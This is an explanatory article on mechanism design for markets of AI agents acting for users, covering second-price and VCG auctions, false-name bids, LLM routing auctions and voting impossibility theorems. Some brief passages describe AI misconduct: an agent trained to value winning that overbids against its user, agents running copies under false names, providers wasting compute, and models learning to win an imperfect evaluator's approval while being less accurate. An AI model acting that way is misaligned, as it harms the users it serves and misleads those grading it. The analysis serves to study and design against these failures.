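# Mechanism design for systems of many AI agents that act for people

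## What is a mechanism, and when is it incentive-compatible?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory about writing rules for participants who have different aims and who each know things the others don't. Auctions, voting procedures and tax schedules are examples of such rules. Most of game theory takes the rules of an interaction as given and studies how participants will behave, whereas mechanism design starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. The theory dates from the 1960s, and its founders had people and firms in mind. According to Novikov's (2026) survey of the field, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, learning AI systems have both taken part in mechanisms and designed them since 2023.

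### One slot, three agents

Suppose a computing cluster has one open slot and three AI agents request it, each for a different user. The slot is worth $10 to Ana, $8 to Ben and $5 to Carla, and each user has told only their own agent this value. The operator wants to give the slot to the user who values it most. If the operator asks the agents for these values and gives the slot for free to the user with the highest reported value, an agent that works for its user has good reason to exaggerate as much as it can. If the operator instead charges the winner the value its agent reported, the agents will report less than the true values, by an amount that depends on what each expects the others to report. Under both rules, the operator can't assume that the reported values are true.

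A participant's private information is its *type*. Here the type is a single number, but in other problems it includes costs, beliefs or abilities. The *designer*, here the operator, chooses the rules and sticks to them. The *agent* is the software that takes part, and the *user* is the person or organisation it acts for. (Economists use "agent" for any participant, human or not.) An *outcome* is who gets what, and a *payment* is the amount a participant hands over. *Utility* is value minus payment. If Ana gets the slot for $8, her utility is 10 − 8 = 2, and if she gets nothing and pays nothing, it is 0. This formula assumes that a dollar matters equally to a participant whether it is rich or poor, which is harmless for a $10 slot but less so for a house.

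Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who started the field, defined a *mechanism* in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's economics prize, begins its history with this definition. The messages can be bids, votes or whole sentences. In a *direct mechanism*, each message is a report of the sender's type, whether true or false.

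Designers have different goals. An *efficient* mechanism picks the outcome with the greatest total value to the participants, which tonight means that Ana gets the slot. A commercial operator may care more about revenue, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose a single buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A seller who asks a price p makes a sale with probability 1 − p/100, so the expected revenue is p(1 − p/100), which is highest at p = 50. At that price the item stays unsold half the time, even though the buyer almost always values it above zero. With more such buyers in an auction, the minimum price that maximizes expected revenue is still 50.

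*Voluntary participation*, which economists call individual rationality, means that no participant expects to be worse off by taking part. *Budget balance* means that payments among the participants sum to zero, so the mechanism needs no subsidy and leaves no surplus. If Ana, Ben and Carla owned the cluster together, they would also want budget balance, since Ana's payment should then go to the other two. This is hard to arrange because a share in the proceeds can give Ben's and Carla's agents a reason to misreport.

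### The second-price auction

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed a rule that solves the operator's problem. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With truthful bids of 10, 8 and 5, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2. Ben and Carla pay nothing.

To see why no agent can do better by lying, suppose Ben's value is 8. His gain depends on his own bid and the highest rival bid.

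| Highest rival bid | Ben bids 8 (truth) | Ben bids 12 | Ben bids 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | wins, gains 3 | wins, gains 3 | wins, gains 3 |
| 7 | wins, gains 1 | wins, gains 1 | loses, gains 0 |
| 10 | loses, gains 0 | wins, loses $2 | loses, gains 0 |
| 13 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 |

Overbidding changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between Ben's value and his inflated bid, in which case he wins but pays more than the slot is worth to him. Underbidding changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between his lowered bid and his value, in which case he misses a slot he could have had for less than it is worth to him. The same reasoning applies to any value and any false bid. Ben's bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays, so a bid of 8 works like an instruction to buy at any price below 8.

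The price needs to be exactly the bid the winner had to beat. Vickrey considered charging the third-highest bid instead and found that it would not be an improvement. Under that rule, if Ana bids 10 and Carla bids 5, Ben could bid 12, win, and pay only 5 for a slot worth 8 to him. He would gain by overbidding, and the slot would go to the wrong user.

A truthful bid never does worse than an untruthful one under Vickrey's rule, but some untruthful bids do equally well. Carla's agent could bid 9, still lose, and raise Ana's price from 8 to 9 at no cost to Carla. The argument for truthful bidding doesn't rule out such spite. Vickrey also assumed that bidders do not collude. He saw that a seller could plant a fake bid just under the top one, so he wanted a trustworthy third party to collect and certify the bids.

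### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. An agent that bids Ana's full value of $10 gains her nothing even when it wins, so it should bid less. No single bid is best against everything the other agents might do. If Ben's agent bids $8, the best bid for Ana is $8.01, but if Ben's agent bids $6, it is $6.01.

Vickrey worked out what bidders should do if they share the same beliefs about one another. Suppose all three agents know that the values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. If the other two bid two-thirds of their values, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A bid of b beats one rival with probability b/8 and both with probability b²/64, so a bidder with value v expects to gain (v − b)b²/64. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2b(v − b) = b², or b = 2v/3. Bidding two-thirds is therefore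 the best reply to two rivals who bid two-thirds, and the three strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone. With N bidders, the fraction is (N − 1)/N.

The agents would bid about 6.67, 5.33 and 3.33. Ana would win again and pay 6.67, less than the 8 she pays under the second-price rule. But on average the operator earns the same from both rules. The second-highest of three such values averages 6. The highest averages 9, and the winner bids two-thirds of it, which also averages 6.

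To work out that it should bid two-thirds of its user's value in the first-price auction, an agent must know how many rivals it has, how their values are distributed, and that they have all done the same calculation. If Ben's agent gets this wrong and bids 7, it beats Ana's 6.67 and the slot goes to the user who values it less. Vickrey expected such misallocations when bidders differ considerably or aren't sophisticated enough to find the equilibrium. In the second-price auction, an agent only needs to know what the slot is worth to its own user.

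### Strategy-proof and Bayesian incentive-compatible

A direct mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if reporting one's type truthfully is a best choice, and there is a strong and a weak way to make that precise. Write Uᵢ(r, s; t) for the utility of participant i when its true type is t, it reports r, and the others report s. The mechanism is *strategy-proof* if, for every participant i and for all t, r and s,

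Uᵢ(t, s; t) ≥ Uᵢ(r, s; t).

Truth is then a best choice whatever the others report, honest or not. The second-price auction passes this test. The mechanism is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if, for every participant i and for all t and r,

E[Uᵢ(t, S; t)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(r, S; t)],

where S stands for the true types of the others and E averages over what participant i believes those types to be. Truth is then best on average, provided that the others are truthful. An inequality that holds for each s also holds on average, so every strategy-proof mechanism passes the weaker test as well.

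The reverse does not hold. The economist Roger Myerson gives a counterexample in his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and all combinations are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's report is higher, recommends a trade at the price halfway between the two reports. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 from the low-value buyer and $50 from the high-value buyer, or $30 on average. If the seller claims a value of $80 instead, the price is $90 half the time and there is no trade otherwise, which averages $45, so the seller will lie.

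Myerson's fix keeps the price of 50 when the reports are 0 and 100. If they are 0 and 20, or 80 and 100, the trade goes ahead only five times in six, at prices of 20 and 80 respectively. The same seller now expects ½ × ⅚ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 33.33 from honesty and ½ × ⅚ × 80 = 33.33 from lying, so lying gains the seller nothing. The drawback of securing honesty this way is that one time in twelve the two fail to make a trade that would have helped both.

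The repaired plan also depends on each side reporting in private. A seller who first learned that the buyer had reported 100 would lie, because honesty would bring a sure 50 and lying an expected ⅚ × 80 = 66.67. So the plan is Bayesian incentive-compatible but not strategy-proof. This difference matters in practice for software agents that may read each other's messages.

### The revelation principle

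Most real mechanisms are not direct, because people haggle, bid in rounds and make offers. By the *revelation principle*, whatever any mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism achieves too. A designer looking for the best possible rules can therefore search only the incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

The proof builds the participants' strategies into the rules. Take any mechanism, with a rule h that turns messages into outcomes and payments, and take an equilibrium in which participant i sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ) when its type is tᵢ. Now let the designer ask for types instead, work out the message that each participant would have sent, and apply the old rule:

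h*(t₁, …, tₙ) = h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

A participant of type t who reports r under the new rules gets what it would have got under the old ones by sending the message meant for type r. The old strategies formed an equilibrium, so sending that message would not have made the participant better off, and reporting r does not do so now. Telling the truth is therefore a best choice, and the outcomes are the same as before. If the old strategies were best whatever the others did, the new mechanism is strategy-proof, and if they were best only on average, it is Bayesian incentive-compatible.

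When the construction is applied to the first-price auction, the agent with the highest report wins and pays two-thirds of what it reported. Ana's agent reports 10 and pays 6.67. Reporting 9 would be the same as bidding 6 in the original auction, which was worse on average than bidding 6.67. But if Ana's agent saw the others report 8 and 5, it would report a cent above 8, so this mechanism too is only Bayesian incentive-compatible.

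Myerson extended the revelation principle to hidden actions. A mediator collects confidential reports and recommends an action to each participant. The plan is incentive-compatible if every participant is willing to report honestly and follow the recommendation. This version covers an agent hired for a task when nobody can observe how much effort the agent puts in.

The principle is mainly a tool for proofs. If no truthful direct mechanism can reach some goal, then no mechanism can. It guarantees much less about rules that somebody has to run. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) notes that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions, and that a researcher who has found the best one must still translate it back into something more realistic. For example, the two-thirds rule is correct for three bidders with evenly spread values,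 but a designer who misjudged the number of bidders or the spread of their values would have built in the wrong strategy.

The principle also doesn't imply that truth-telling is the only equilibrium. Suppose that in the second-price auction Ben's agent bids 20 while the other two bid 0. Ben wins and pays nothing. Ana's agent could outbid him only by paying 20 for a slot worth 10 to her, so it has no reason to change its bid, and neither do the other agents. This equilibrium has the wrong winner and no revenue. It is less worrying because it requires Ben's agent to bid recklessly, but other mechanisms have bad equilibria that don't require reckless bids. In the *double auction*, where a buyer and seller each name a price and trade at a price between the two if the buyer's is higher, there are infinitely many equilibria, and the worst yield no gains from trade.

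Finally, the proof assumes that the participants are already in equilibrium and does not show how they got there. A participant that misunderstands a strategy-proof rule can still bid badly under it.

### A short history

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economic institutions serve to communicate information scattered among many people. Hurwicz made a mathematical theory of this in 1960 and added incentive compatibility in 1972. Vickrey introduced his auction between those dates, and by 1973 Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves had extended its idea to joint decisions such as whether to build a bridge. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is named after the three of them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance leaves room for strategic voting. He also stated the first version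 of the revelation principle, for strategies that are best whatever the others do. Several people then independently extended it to the Bayesian case, among them Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, and Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. In 1977 Eric Maskin addressed the problem of bad equilibria by characterising the goals for which a designer can find rules whose equilibria are all good. In Moscow, V. N. Burkov had formulated a "fair play principle" in 1969, which Novikov treats as the counterpart of the revelation principle; early on, neither school cited the other. Vickrey shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1996, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared it in 2007.

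### What the theory assumes about its participants

All these results assume that each participant has stable aims. Ben has a value of 8, and the mechanism gives him a reason to reveal it. But if his agent would put the value at 8 under one wording of its instructions and at 5 under another, the agent has no single type to report, and the inequalities above are not well defined.

The theory also assumes that participants find their best choice, but an agent that learns by trial and error may not. In two of the four rows of the table above, all three of Ben's bids earn the same, so an agent that saw only its own results would learn nothing from those rows about which bid is best. Learning gets harder when the other agents are learning too, because their behaviour keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can treat its rivals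 as part of a fixed environment only while their behaviour stays the same.

The theory also assumes that the agent wants what its user wants. Vickrey doubted this even for people. He wrote that an official who handles a sale for a government or a large company "might not be adequately motivated to serve the interests of his principal", and might join the top bidder in paying the second bidder to keep quiet, so that the price drops to the third-highest bid. The utility in the inequalities is that of whoever decides what to report. If Ben's agent has learned in training to care about winning auctions, it will bid $12 for a slot worth $8 to Ben, even under a strategy-proof rule, and Ben will pay $10 for it.

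## How can truth-telling be made to produce the best outcome for the group?

The second-price auction applies when one participant gets the item and the others get nothing. Other decisions, such as which plan a group of agents will carry out, affect everyone. The VCG mechanism applies the same idea to any choice among outcomes, if participants can make payments.

### Charging each participant for the harm to the others

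Suppose agents A, B and C must choose between plan X and plan Y. A's user values X at 10, B's user values Y at 7 and C's user values Y at 5. Each user values the other plan at 0. Y is the efficient choice because its total value is 12, while X's is 10.

As with the slot, the agents would exaggerate if reports were free and understate if the winners paid what they reported, with B's agent now also hoping that C's report would carry the plan. Under the VCG mechanism, the designer chooses the outcome with the greatest reported total. Each participant then pays the best total the others could have had without it, minus the total the others get at the chosen outcome. Write W₋ᵢ(x) for the total value that everyone except i reports for outcome x, and x* for the chosen outcome. Participant i pays

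pᵢ = maxₓ W₋ᵢ(x) − W₋ᵢ(x*).

| | Others' best total without it | Others' total at Y | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (plan Y) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 (plan X) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 10 (plan X) | 7 | 3 | 2 |

B pays 5, because the other two would have had X, worth 10 to them, without B, but get Y, worth only 5 to them, when B takes part. A's participation doesn't change the outcome, so A pays nothing. The second-price auction is a special case of this rule. Without Ana, the slot would have gone to Ben, who values it at 8, so Ana pays 8.

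B and C together pay 8. That money has to leave the group, so the mechanism does not balance its budget.

### Why truth is a best choice

Write tᵢ(x) for participant i's true value for outcome x and vᵢ(x) for the value it reports. The proof takes three lines.

1. Participant i ends up with tᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = [tᵢ(x*) + W₋ᵢ(x*)] − maxₓ W₋ᵢ(x).
2. The last term doesn't depend on i's report, so i is best off if x* makes the bracket as large as possible.
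3. The designer picks x* to maximize vᵢ(x) + W₋ᵢ(x), which is the same as the bracket if i reports the truth.

The proof holds whether or not the others are honest, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. In the example, B pays 5 for any report above 5. If B's agent reports less than 5, X wins and B loses its gain of 2. A's agent can make X win by reporting 13, but A then pays 12 for a plan worth 10 to it.

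A truthful participant's gain is the highest total value the group can achieve when it takes part, minus the highest total the others can achieve without it. This gain can't be negative if nobody dislikes any outcome, so participation can be voluntary.

The third line requires the designer to find the actual maximum. This is easy with two plans, but a sale of 30 different items has over a billion possible bundles, and finding the best way to divide the items may take too long. If the designer settles for a roughly good outcome, that outcome no longer maximizes what a truthful participant cares about, and the participant may do better by lying.

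### Two users who exaggerate together

The proof covers only one agent lying at a time, and two agents can gain by lying together. Suppose B's and C's agents both report 11 for Y. Without B, C's report of 11 would still beat A's 10, so the others would still get Y and B pays 11 − 11 = 0. C also pays 0 for the same reason, so together they save 8 compared with reporting truthfully.

Cartels often break down because each member can gain by cheating on the others, but neither member can do so here. Once C's agent reports 11, B pays nothing whether its own agent reports 11 or the true 7. If only B's agent exaggerates, B still pays 5 and C pays nothing. Each exaggeration therefore helps the other user at no cost to the user whose agent makes it.

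Y was the right plan here anyway, so the collusion hurts only whoever collects the payments. But if the true values had been 3 and 4, the same two reports would have selected a plan worth 7 over one worth 10. The colluders need some idea of what A will report. If A's agent reports 20, Y still wins by 22 to 20, but B and C each pay 20 − 11 = 9, so B loses 2 and C loses 4.

### One user with two agents

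Suppose a single user, D, who values Y at 8, replaces B and C. If D runs one honest agent, X wins by 10 to 8, as it should. If that agent reports 11 instead, Y wins, but D pays 10 for a plan worth 8. So with only one agent, D can't gain by lying.

If D uses two agents that each report a value of 11 for Y, Y wins by 22 to 10. Removing either agent alone would not change the result, so neither pays. D gets a plan worth 8 for free, and the group's total value falls from 10 to 8.

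Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied this kind of fraud in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2004). They were thinking of bidders with several e-mail addresses, and noted that another address is easy to get while identifying everyone on the internet is nearly impossible. A bidder can use false names alone, whereas collusion requires a partner with compatible interests and some trust between the two.

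AI agents make the problem worse because a copy of an agent can register, negotiate and pay without its user's attention, so someone who runs one agent can run a hundred for little more than the computing cost. If the designer knew that D was behind both agents, it could add up their reports, treat D as one participant and charge D 10, and the fraud would no longer be profitable. The designer therefore needs to know which user each agent acts for.

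### The price of rules that withstand false names

A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if reporting the truth under a single name is a best choice whatever other participants do. Yokoo and colleagues showed that the VCG mechanism is not false-name-proof in a *combinatorial auction*, where participants can bid on bundles of items. Suppose two slots are for sale. One user values each slot at 7 and both at 14, and a rival has no use for a single slot but values the pair at 12. The user pays 12 for both slots if it bids under one name. If it uses two names, each bidding 7 for a different slot, it pays 12 − 7 = 5 per name, or 10 in all.

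They also proved that no efficient combinatorial auction is false-name-proof. In an example of the argument, the rival again values only the pair, at 12.

- Two different users each want a different slot and value it at 10. An efficient rule gives them the slots. Each would also have won with a value of 3, since 3 + 10 is more than 12, and a user with that value would refuse to pay more than 3. So neither can pay more than 3, or it would gain by reporting 3.
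- One user values each slot at 10 and the pair at 20. Under two names it could get both slots for at most 6. A false-name-proof rule must therefore charge it at most 6 under one name.
- One user values each slot at 5 and the pair at 10. An efficient rule gives the pair to the rival. But this user can report 10 and 20 instead, get both slots for at most 6, and gain at least 4.

So a designer who fears false names must give up some efficiency. The simplest safe rule is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction, where an extra name can only raise the price. But if two users each value one slot at 7, the bundle goes to the rival, and the total value is 12 instead of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents another rule that withstands false names. It doesn't guarantee efficiency either, but it produced more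 value than the single bundle in the paper's simulations.

The designer can sometimes avoid this tradeoff. Yokoo and colleagues found that the VCG mechanism is safe from false names when a newcomer never adds more to a larger group's best total than it would to a smaller one. The X/Y example violates this condition because adding C to A alone leaves the best total at 10, while adding C to A and B raises it from 10 to 12. The condition holds when the items are identical and each further one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Hours on interchangeable machines may well meet these requirements, but joint plans and bundles of complementary tools generally won't.

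A rule that stops false names may still allow collusion. In another of their examples, two bidders want two goods. One values the first good at 10 and the second at 9, and the other has these values reversed. Each values the pair at 18. Under the VCG mechanism, honest bidders each get their favourite good, pay 8 and gain 2. If each claims to have no use for the other's favourite, both pay nothing and gain 10. The mechanism is false-name-proof for these values, so neither bidder could have gained alone by misreporting or using false names. A rule that stops collusion may also allow false names. If a seller picks a winner at random from all who bid above a fixed price, colluders gain nothing by misreporting, but a bidder can improve its chance of winning by bidding under several names.

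### Auctions among AI models

Services such as OpenRouter pass each user's query to one of many competing language models, a task known as *routing*. A model's provider knows more than the service about what an answer will cost and how good it is likely to be. An auction can get providers to reveal this information. Because the providers are selling, it is a reverse auction. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid.

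Providers mostly charge a fixed price per token (a piece of a word). *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this rewards waste. In the paper's example, a provider can run its model briefly or at length, and charges its costs plus 25%. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

| Mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total |
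|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Long | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The only competitor's best offer would leave the user with about $0.38, so the provider keeps the customer in either mode and picks the long one. In experiments with models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, Artola Velasco and colleagues found inefficiency of up to 19% under such pricing.

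In the proposed auction, providers bid a price together with an expected quality, and the winner's pay depends on how far its offer exceeds the runner-up's. In the simplest version, the winner keeps the whole difference. The competitor, bidding at cost, can offer the user at most $0.50. The first provider then earns 1.15 − 0.50 = $0.65 in short mode and $0.30 in long mode, so it chooses short mode, which is efficient. However, the user gets $0.50 instead of the earlier $0.55. An efficient auction maximizes the combined gain of the user and the winner, but most of that gain goes to the winner when the runner-up is weak.

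Buyers often don't know a provider's quality in advance. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a platform that measures quality as providers answer requests. Each provider keeps a standing bid. The platform grades every answer and drops a provider once its quality is almost certainly below the user's threshold. It chooses the lowest bidder among the rest, after an adjustment that favors providers it has rarely tried, and pays the winner the highest bid with which it would still have won.

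Their guarantee of honesty is weaker than strategy-proofness. Bidding its estimated cost gives a provider the best worst-case result when it doesn't know its rivals or how many queries will come. In tests on mathematics and question answering, the profit margin of the cheapest qualified provider ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the threshold. Competition protects the user much better when that margin is low.

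In an ordinary reverse auction for one query, a provider can't gain by entering its model twice, since the second bid can only lower its pay. But this platform pays the maximum price for each provider's first query and for later trial queries, so a provider that listed the same model under ten names would collect those payments ten times.

Copies under separate owners can also help a market. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) examines a scheme in which agents buy and sell the right to carry out the next step of a job. It notes that earlier theory assumed every agent has an exact clone. The top two bids are then equal, and whoever finishes a step receives the full value of its work from the next buyer. When the models differ, the second bid is lower than the first, and full payment is no longer guaranteed.

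Some systems use the word "auction" more loosely. In *Agora* (2026), the system itself computes each agent's bid from a calibrated confidence estimate and the agent's cost and speed. That may allocate work well, but it does not by itself give a self-interested provider a reason to reveal its costs. Those costs are also hard to track from outside. For example, an agent can serve a query more cheaply if it still holds the relevant context in memory, which *IEMAS* (2026), a design for matching tasks to agents, has to take into account.

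### Paying an agent that may fail

When agents can fail, the VCG payment has to change. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) consider a buyer with one task worth V. Agent i would succeed with probability pᵢ at a cost of cᵢ, and only that agent knows both values. The efficient choice is the agent with the highest expected surplus, pᵢV − cᵢ.

The usual formula would pay the winner according to the value the buyer expects to get, which the buyer can only compute from the winner's own claim about its reliability. Every agent would therefore claim that it is certain to succeed. The proof above does not apply because it required that the others' values at a given outcome not depend on i's report, and here they do.

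The solution is to wait and see what happens. Let H be the highest expected surplus that any other agent offers, or zero if none is positive. The winner receives V − H if it succeeds and pays H if it fails. Its expected gain from winning is

pᵢ(V − H) − (1 − pᵢ)H − cᵢ = (pᵢV − cᵢ) − H.

This is its true surplus minus H, which it can't influence, as in a second-price auction. It wants to win exactly when its true surplus exceeds H, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases.

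Suppose V is 210 and there are three agents.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 wins. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19. If agent 1 claimed to be certain of success, it would win with an apparent surplus of 180. Under the old formula it would collect 210 − 129 = 81 whether or not it succeeded, and profit by 51 after its costs. Under the new formula it would receive 81 if it succeeded and pay 129 if it failed. Both results are equally likely, so it would expect to lose 54 after its costs.

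An honest agent can still lose heavily through bad luck. Porter and colleagues knew of no general way to remove this risk.

When tasks are worth something only in combination, getting truthful reports can also cost the buyer more than the job is worth. Suppose a job is worth 3 if two agents both complete their parts and nothing otherwise, and each part costs its agent either 0 or 2. If one part costs 2 and the other 0, the job is worth doing, so the agent with the higher cost must receive at least 2. If both parts cost 0, either agent could claim a cost of 2 and receive that payment, so each must receive at least 2 for telling the truth. The buyer then pays at least 4 for a job worth 3.

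### A routing auction with an imperfect judge

Porter and colleagues assumed that everyone can see whether the task succeeded, which is often untrue when the task is answering a query with a language model. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to a buyer that relies on an automatic evaluator, which may accept wrong answers and reject right ones. The provider with the highest reported surplus answers the query. It receives V − H if the evaluator accepts the answer and pays H if not.

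A provider now does best to report a surplus based on its chance of *acceptance*. This holds whatever the others report, as long as rivals' bids contain no information about how the evaluator will judge the provider's own answer. If such information could shift the provider's estimate of that chance by at most δ, lying gains it at most Vδ, where V is the query's value. For a query worth 20 and a shift of five percentage points, the gain is at most 1.

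The evaluator's mistakes also cost the buyer money. On average, the buyer keeps H plus V times the difference between the winner's chance of being right and the chance that the evaluator accepts its answer. If queries are worth 20 and the evaluator's acceptance rate is ten percentage points higher than the rate of correct answers, the mistakes cost the buyer an average of 2 per query, so the buyer loses money overall unless H averages at least 2.

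Chen and colleagues first simulated five providers. The two highest surpluses were 5.25 and 4.81, close enough that small errors could change the winner. Efficiency stayed near the best achievable level when the providers accounted for the evaluator's noise, but fell sharply when they ignored it.

They then compared the auction with five conventional routers on recorded answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, measuring average quality over a shared range of costs. On a 100-point scale, the auction beat the best competing router by 3.0 points in programming and 1.7 in mathematics, and by half a point or less on the other four sets of questions. The auction also scaled better. With 11 models, the auctioneer needed about 2.2 seconds in total for training and computation, while a conventional router that has to be retrained as models join needed 16.4.

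These results support using the auction to route queries, but they provide little evidence about incentives, because no provider in the test tried to game the rules. Each bid came from a small neural network trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

Providers may be better placed than a central router to make the predictions because they know more about their own models. When the experimenters mixed 10% of the correct answer into the predictions, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 78.5 to 90.0, but no real provider has that information. When they used results on similar past questions, a more realistic source, the score reached 78.9.

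In practice, providers would have to deposit money to cover their penalties, and the proofs don't extend to capped penalties. Every query also goes to every bidder, which exposes a user's prompt to companies that never answer it.

Chen and colleagues also warn that providers may learn to win the evaluator's approval in ways that hurt the user. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time but sounds convincing enough that the evaluator accepts 90% of its answers, while another is right 80% of the time and has 80% of its answers accepted. If both cost 2 and a right answer is worth 20, their honest reports of expected value minus cost, based on acceptance rates, are 16 and 14, so the query goes to the model that is right less often.

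## What can no mechanism achieve?

The VCG mechanism works only if participants can make payments, if somebody outside the group can absorb a surplus or cover a deficit, and if the designer wants the outcome with the greatest total value and can compute it. Several classical theorems show how much a designer loses when one of these conditions fails.

### Voting without payments

Suppose three agents choose among plans X, Y and Z by majority vote, without payments. They first vote between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z. Their users rank the plans as follows.

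| User | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Carla | Z | X | Y |

If every agent votes truthfully, X beats Y and then Z beats X, so Ana gets her worst plan. If Ana's agent instead votes for Y in the first round, as if Y were her favourite, Y beats X and then Z, so she gets her middle plan.

Changing the order of the votes or giving points for each rank would only make the problem arise in other cases. Gibbard's 1973 theorem, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, covers all such rules. In the form Novikov gives, it applies to any rule that picks one of three or more outcomes without using chance or payments, provided that participants may have any strict ranking and every outcome wins for some set of reports. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is *dictatorial*, meaning that one fixed participant always gets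 its favourite.

The proof starts with one agent changing its report, which changes the winning plan from X to Y. If the rule is strategy-proof, the old report must rank X above Y, because otherwise an agent with those preferences would gain by sending the new report. Likewise, the new report must rank Y above X. So a winning plan can lose only if some agent moves it below another plan. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) combines this property with unanimity, the requirement that a plan wins if everyone ranks it first. A rule has both properties exactly when it is strategy-proof and every plan can win for some set of reports.

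The rest of the argument concerns groups that can block a plan, an idea used in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021). A group can block Y with X if Y never wins when everyone in the group prefers X to Y. All the participants together can block any plan with any other. Now suppose that Ana's and Carla's agents can also do this as a pair. In the table, both users prefer X to Y, so Y can't win.

- If X wins, Ana's agent has blocked Z alone, because Ben and Carla both prefer Z to X.
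- If Z wins, Carla's agent has blocked Y alone, because Ana and Ben both prefer Y to Z.

A further step shows that whoever can block one plan with another can do the same for every pair of plans, so one of the two agents has the full blocking power by itself. For a larger group, repeating the argument narrows the group with this power to a single participant, who can block every plan except its own favourite.

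### What a designer can do instead of voting

With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof. The theorem's conclusion can also fail if the possible preferences are limited. For example, if the outcomes lie on a line and everyone prefers points closer to their own favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof.

Letting the rule use chance helps less. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a strategy-proof rule also never picks an outcome when another is better for everyone, it must be a lottery over dictators, such as drawing one agent at random and adopting its favourite. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) restates this result. Such a draw treats the agents equally, but it can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose each of ten users values a different plan at 10, all of them value a shared second choice at 9, and every other plan is worth nothing to them.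 The lottery produces a total value of 10, while the compromise would have produced 90.

A designer could also give up strategy-proofness and require only that every equilibrium lead to the right outcome when the agents know one another's preferences. Novikov explains that this doesn't enlarge the set of possible rules if each rule must select a single winner and enough different preference rankings are possible.

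Payments help much more, since the VCG mechanism is strategy-proof for any number of outcomes. But they don't let the designer pursue any goal it likes. According to a theorem by Kevin Roberts, if there are at least three outcomes, all of which can win, and participants may assign any values to them, every strategy-proof rule picks the outcome x that maximizes

k₁v₁(x) + … + kₙvₙ(x) + C(x).

The designer chooses the weights kᵢ and the bonuses C(x) in advance. For example, the designer can count Ana's dollars twice or give plan X a $5 bonus. But no weights and bonuses will always select the plan that is best for the worst-off user.

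### A buyer and a seller

In Myerson's example, getting a buyer and a seller to be honest meant losing one trade in twelve. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that some such loss is usually unavoidable. They assumed that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, that the two intervals overlap, and that both sides want to maximize their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism is both efficient and voluntary without a subsidy.

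Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $1. Trade is efficient whenever v is greater than c, which happens half the time. The average gain in those cases is 1/3 of a dollar, so efficient trade yields 1/6 of a dollar on average, or about 17 cents. Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. If v is 90 cents and c is 30 cents, the buyer pays 30 cents, the seller receives 90, and somebody else must supply the other 60 cents. This subsidy equals the gain from trade, so it also averages 1/6 of a dollar.

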